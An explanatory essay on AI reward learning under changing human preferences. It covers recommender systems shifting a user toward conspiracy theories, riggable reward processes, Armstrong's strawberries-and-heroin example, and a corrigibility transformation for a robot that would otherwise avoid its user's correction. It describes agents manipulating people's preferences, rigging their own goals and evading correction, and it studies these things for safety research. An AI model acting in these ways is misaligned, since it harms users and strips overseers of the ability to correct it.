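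Judging all events by one of Bob's reward functions avoids adding up the scores of different selves, but the functions disagree. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 to a policy of never showing videos and −300 to a policy of always showing them. He would object to the videos even at times when Bob had come to like them. Conspiracy theorist Bob gives the same two policies −300 and 300. The two have opposite preferences about the video at every step, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

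Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows both reward functions and exactly how the videos affect Bob. The agent has learned all of these facts about Bob, but they don't determine what it should do. This supports a limited version of the second premise. Even when there is a fact about what a person wants in each state of mind, there may be no further fact about which state of mind has authority.

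A critic might say that the scores are wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for Bob, he should score the first video low enough to outweigh all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracy theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

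Another suggestion is to treat Bob's state of mind as part of the situation, as one could treat hunger, and use a single reward function that takes it into account. The designers would still have to decide how that function scores each step. If it scores each step by how Bob feels at the time, it is the same as the real-time reward. Otherwise, they have to choose which version of Bob judges each step.

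### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences change, and find flaws in all of them.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages the agent to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
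| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the development of their preferences alone | May leave the agent able to do almost nothing |
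| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Makes the agent less capable, and still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers' choice, and can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

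Several of these protect Bob if he starts in his natural state. Unambiguous improvement protects him because natural Bob would be worse off with any video. But it also stops an AI personal trainer from helping Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want to be nudged into exercising. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad for the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she will be tired and won't want it.

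Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want the trainer to nudge Diana, although others would find that paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller description could include the facts that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, but designers would still have to decide that those differences matter.

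The comparison uses small invented examples to show that each of the eight proposals it covers can fail, but it doesn't prove that no acceptable notion exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

### Work since 2024

Later research has extended the problem without solving it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which preferences an AI should follow when a person's moral preferences change over time. It suggests that the AI should probably adopt the person's later answers if they reflect more careful thought. If the person has started to ignore some of the information, their earlier answers may be the better guide. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the person changed, which the answers alone may not reveal.

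*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than a single user, and examines how the strength of an AI system's alignment interacts with environmental change, the connections between people and the differences among them.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that requiring unambiguous improvement would often mean doing nothing. It proposes limiting how much a person's preferences may change and how much their immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values may conflict. It also requires that the person not end up too dissatisfied with what happened.

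The requirement about later dissatisfaction alone would allow the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he is content as one. The cap on change and a further condition that preference changes rest on sound beliefs would probably protect him, but designers would have to decide how much conflict, dissatisfaction or change to tolerate.

### Strawberries and heroin

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong contrasts two ways an AI might change what someone wants. In the first, a person feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and correctly says they wouldn't enjoy them. The AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries and persuades them to try some, and they come to love them. In the second, the AI forces heroin on someone who doesn't want it, and they then want more. Most people would find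 the first change acceptable, but almost nobody would accept the second.

In both cases, the AI changes what a person wants and the person welcomes the result. Forbidding the AI to affect preferences at all would rule out the heroin, but it would also stop people from learning how their own tastes develop. Armstrong adds that a very powerful AI might see little difference between arguing and forcing, since either would reliably produce the result. He concludes that designers must include our own judgements about what makes the cases different in the bridging assumptions the AI uses to interpret behaviour.

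The examples differ in both how the AI changes the person and what the person comes to want. Swapping the methods shows that both matter. Gently talking someone into a heroin habit would still be wrong, and so would holding someone down and feeding them strawberries.

These differences are factual, and an AI could learn without anyone's value judgements that heroin is addictive and dangerous and that force is not persuasion. But strawberries and heroin also differ in colour and price, and facts about the drug don't give the AI a reason to care about addiction and force instead.

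The AI might learn which differences matter by asking people which changes they consider acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe two tests of this kind for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein accept a nudge if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. This test would accept the heroin if the person approved of it after the dose. Pettigrew requires the person to agree both before and after that the nudge is beneficial. This test excludes the heroin and allows the strawberries only if the person could already see the benefit of acquiring a taste for them.

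Pettigrew's test gives better results here, but preferring it is itself a value judgement. An AI that can change what people want to eat may also be able to change which kinds of influence they approve of, so their prior approval is useful only if the AI hasn't already shaped it.

### Coming to value something new

The strawberry eater found out something about their own tastes. People sometimes also seem to learn that something they didn't care about was worth caring about all along. If that is possible, there are values to learn, and a change in someone's preferences can be a discovery.

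The philosopher Agnes Callard defends this view in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a college student who doesn't much enjoy classical music but suspects she is missing something, and signs up for a music appreciation class. Another course would better satisfy her present desires. She also can't explain exactly what she hopes to gain, because she would already have to appreciate the music to explain it.

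Callard says that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that such a reason appeals both to the person someone is now and to the person they are trying to become. The student knows that she only partly grasps the value she is after, and she comes to understand it better as she listens and practises. Callard argues that changes to the self can be rational, although she denies that the usual theory of decision-making explains how. Carroll and colleagues mistakenly list her among philosophers who think that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self.

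Callard's account also addresses a puzzle about how people could create new values for themselves. If a new value follows from someone's old ones, it isn't really new, but if it doesn't, it seems to be an accident. This resembles the argument that nothing can learn a final goal. Callard answers that the student has some sense of the music's value before she fully values it herself, so the change is neither automatic nor arbitrary.

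One of Thomason's objections is that it is hard to tell aspiring from pretending. Someone who wants to like yoga may not know whether they feel relaxed in class or are just telling themselves so, and their friends may not know either. Looking back doesn't always help, because someone who exercises at dawn only for lack of other free time may gradually become a morning person and see the benefits without ever having aspired to it. An AI observing a change of preference would face the same difficulty.

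*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants seem to respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. If so, her account may not fit someone who takes a music class because a song made them want more.

A more serious problem here is that Callard assumes there are values to discover. She denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, because she thinks there is no real value in being one. Thomason worries that this makes the idea of value too moral. The singer Lemmy Kilmister wanted Motörhead to be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world", and the band could work towards that as patiently as any music student.

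Callard's account shows how someone could learn a value, if there is one to learn, without fully appreciating it beforehand. It doesn't show which changes of preference count as learning. Bob could say that he glimpsed something worthwhile in the conspiracy videos and kept watching until he understood it, just as the student did with classical music. Callard would have to judge that the videos had no real value before she could deny that Bob had learned to appreciate one.

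## Arguments for a strict and a loose use of the word "learning"

Calling a process learning affects what people conclude about it. An engineer who hears that a robot has learned what its supervisor wants may check it less carefully than one who hears that it adopted a goal after talking to the supervisor. But the videos affect Bob the same way whether or not we call his change of mind learning, and an agent behaves the same way whatever researchers call the process that supplies its goal.

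Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg used "learning process" for any rule that determines a reward function, even one that lets an AI write its own. In a footnote to a 2020 post introducing this work, Armstrong said it might make more sense to reserve "learning" for unriggable processes and call the general kind something else. He kept the wider use, which he described as a judgement call, because people generally say that an AI is learning when it asks its programmer a question or looks at a coin, and both processes can be riggable.

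Armstrong and colleagues themselves sometimes use the word more strictly. They describe the case where an agent's actions push the expected result in one direction as "not 'learning' in the commonly understood sense".

### Wishful names

The main argument for a strict use is that a name can lead designers to assume something nobody has shown. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) made this complaint about AI programs in general in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, where he called labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it performed part of understanding.

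We can try this on the child who asks a parent for career advice. Suppose we call the rule that turns the child's history into a reward function "G0034". This description gives us no reason to think that the resulting career is the right one, or that the child couldn't have picked it by choosing whom to ask. A designer would have to argue for both claims, but might take them for granted if the rule were called "learning".

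Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies McDermott's criticism to the word "learning". She argues that a machine that had learned something in the human sense could use it in different contexts, which machine learning systems often couldn't do. They have improved at this since 2021, but her point about names doesn't depend on it. She also considers the reply that such words are only shorthand and that specialists know the difference, and answers that the shorthand can still mislead the public and journalists, and can influence how experts think without their noticing.

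Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. These examples show that people talk about machines this way, but not that anyone built a worse system as a result. The evidence is better that specialists can misjudge a process that sounds like learning. For example, Armstrong's analysis showed that finding the honest guard before asking him a question is a riggable process, even though it seems careful.

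### What a strict use would tell an engineer

A strict use would tie "learning" to a property that researchers can test. Given a prior and a reward acquisition process, they can calculate the expected reward function for each action and check whether it depends on the action. For a child who can ask only one question, this means comparing two averages.

*Reward function learning* explains that an agent can use Q-learning if its learning process is unriggable, but may not be able to if the process is riggable. The robot that cooks pizzas and then sets a lever to "cook" settles what the cooking was worth only when it sets the lever. Q-learning would score the cooking when it happened, and so would score it incorrectly. The robot would need a method that waits until the end of the episode to assess each action.

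Exhaustive checks are practical only in small worlds. An agent with four actions and two possible observations per round has 64 possible histories after two rounds, and about a billion after ten. For anything larger, engineers would need a proof based on the structure of the process, and the proof would apply only if their model included everything the agent could do.

Whether a reward process is riggable depends on what the agent knows, so a program could also stop counting as a learner if it found out too much about the people it asks.

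A strict use of "learning" would not prevent false reassurance either. *Reward function learning* points out that a process is uninfluenceable if the agent finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite, or if it follows an infant's random answers. Both processes would count as learning in the strict sense, so an engineer who relied on the word could still deploy a robot with the wrong goal.

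### Processes that a strict use would exclude

The loose use matches ordinary practice in machine learning, where researchers say a system learns a reward function whenever it fits one to data. Under a strict use, much of what they call reward learning would need another name. *Reward function learning* says that processes involving human feedback are generally riggable, including most versions of the approval-directed agent, which does what its overseer would approve of. Armstrong adds that this doesn't make these ideas worthless.

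Some systems are useful because they influence the people who give them feedback. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Suppose a tutor takes its goal from what a student says at the end of term, and can teach in a way that makes the student enjoy proofs. The process that sets its goal is riggable, because its teaching affects what the student will ask for. But the tutor may still learn a lot about the student, such as which explanations they find confusing.

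A defender of the strict use can reply that engineers can still build a process that isn't called learning. They could call the tutor's method "reward acquisition" and keep using it. This reply is fair as long as engineers don't treat the missing label as a reason to choose an unriggable process that is worse in other ways, for example because they might lose the ability to correct the agent.

### Why correctable processes are usually riggable

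Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, but an example shows why it is plausible. Suppose the paper clip robot's supervisor can replace its reward function whenever she dislikes what she sees. If the robot stacks its boxes in the corridor, there is a 60% chance that she will notice how many there are and switch the reward function to pencils. If it stacks them in the basement, the chance is 10%. The robot can therefore set the weight on pencils in its expected reward function to 0.6 or 0.1 by choosing where to put the boxes.

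This process would be unriggable only if the chance of a switch were the same wherever the boxes went. But the supervisor watches the robot so that she can respond to what it does.

Some corrections can be compatible with unriggability. If what the supervisor wants was settled before the robot started, the robot can treat her interventions as evidence of what she wants. It can then take into account that she never visits the basement, and conclude little from her silence about the boxes there. Its average conclusion will be the same wherever it puts the boxes.

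This works only if the robot has a good model of its supervisor. People want to be able to overrule a robot partly because its model of them may be wrong, so a correction has to take effect whatever the robot infers from it. Letting corrections take effect in this way also makes the process riggable. The strict standard therefore conflicts most with the corrections people would need if they had misspecified the feedback.

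Designers could avoid the conflict by fixing the source of the reward in advance, but they would risk locking in preferences that people later abandon. Carroll and colleagues note that even periodically retraining the reward model may not prevent this, because a person the system has influenced, like Bob, may ask for more of the same.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to let people update an agent's goal without giving the agent a reason to resist. Each action has two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. The agent's reward for choosing an action is

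Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts updates, or Q(s, a₀) if it rejects them.

Here, Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value, under the agent's original goal, of taking the action in situation s while rejecting updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's detour around the restaurant costs 0.2 points. Under its original goal, the detour is worth 0.8 and the restaurant route only 0.6, because of the 40% chance that its user will redirect it to the office. With the new reward and a bonus of 0.01, accepting updates is worth 1.01 on the restaurant route and 0.81 on the detour, so the robot now takes the restaurant route and accepts the correction.

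The robot still has no reason to seek out its user. If the shortest route didn't pass the restaurant, the robot would take that route and deliver to the wrong place 40% of the time. Its route still affects which goal it ends up with, so the process remains riggable and wouldn't count as learning in the strict sense, but the robot no longer has a motive to avoid correction.

### Degrees of riggability

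A middle course is to describe how riggable a process is. Armstrong and colleagues define the difference between the expected reward functions of two policies as

D(π, π′) = E(π) − E(π′).

A process is unriggable only if D is zero for every pair of policies. We can also use the size of D to measure how far the agent can shift its expected reward function.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the child's parents have a 90% chance of agreeing, and are then equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". When they disagree, the mother always says "banker" and the father "doctor". The child hears "banker" with probability 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 if it asks its mother, and 0.45 if it asks its father. The difference is

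D(mother, father) = 0.1 × banker function − 0.1 × doctor function.

Asking the mother and asking the father are the two extreme policies, and tossing a coin to decide whom to ask is halfway between them. The child's choice can shift the weight on the banker function by 0.1, compared with 1 when it was certain that its parents would disagree. With the usual scores of 10 points for banking and 1 for medicine, the child expects 5.95 points from asking its mother and 5.05 from asking its father. Choosing its mother therefore gains it 0.9 points, compared with 9 when it was certain they would disagree.

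Reducing riggability limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. If both reward functions gave half a point less for asking the mother, the child would still ask her, because its expected reward would be 5.45, compared with 5.05 for asking the father. It would be certain to lose reward by doing so, since both functions score asking the father higher. But it wouldn't give up a full point to ask her, whereas the child who was certain of both answers would have given up almost nine.

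The shift in weight doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If banking were worth 1,000 points, the shift would still be 0.1, but the child would gain 99.9 points by asking its mother. Designers would need to know both the shift and the gain.

The agent's choice can also influence individual cases without changing the average. We can measure how often the choice makes any difference, following the analogy with treatment effects that Carey suggested to Armstrong. The table gives this frequency for four versions of the example.

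| Parents' answers | Largest shift in weight | How often the choice of parent matters | Difference in expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Agree 90% of the time, otherwise either may say "banker" with equal probability | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Agree 90% of the time, otherwise the mother says "banker" | 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Always disagree, and the mother says "banker" | 1 | 100% | 9 |

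The process in the second row is unriggable only while the child can't predict its parents' disagreements. If the child reads its mother's diary, as in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, it can choose to ask her when the diary shows she would say "banker", and ask its father otherwise. It will then hear "banker" 55% of the time, or 45% if it does the reverse, so the largest shift rises from 0 to 0.1. In this example, extra information can never raise the shift above the share of cases in which the choice of parent matters.

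The measured degree of riggability also depends on which actions the agent can take. If the designers' model of the password bot in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* omitted the bot's ability to send any message, they would calculate a shift of zero.

Since nobody can list everything a deployed system might do, measuring what it actually does may be easier. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward function develops under the agent's policy with how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Their definition is all-or-nothing, but researchers could measure the size of the difference. This would describe the agent's actual effect on people, but not how large that effect could have been.

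Even with a good measure of riggability, someone would have to decide how much is compatible with learning. A shift of 0.1 might be acceptable when a robot is choosing between paper clips and pencils, but not when a medical system is finding out whether a patient wants an operation. Armstrong and colleagues left to later research whether processes could be "almost unriggable" and also easier to specify and modify at run time. Nobody seems to have published such a process since. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* doesn't offer an approximate version, and *Corrigibility Transformation* changes the agent's incentives without limiting how far its actions can shift its goal.
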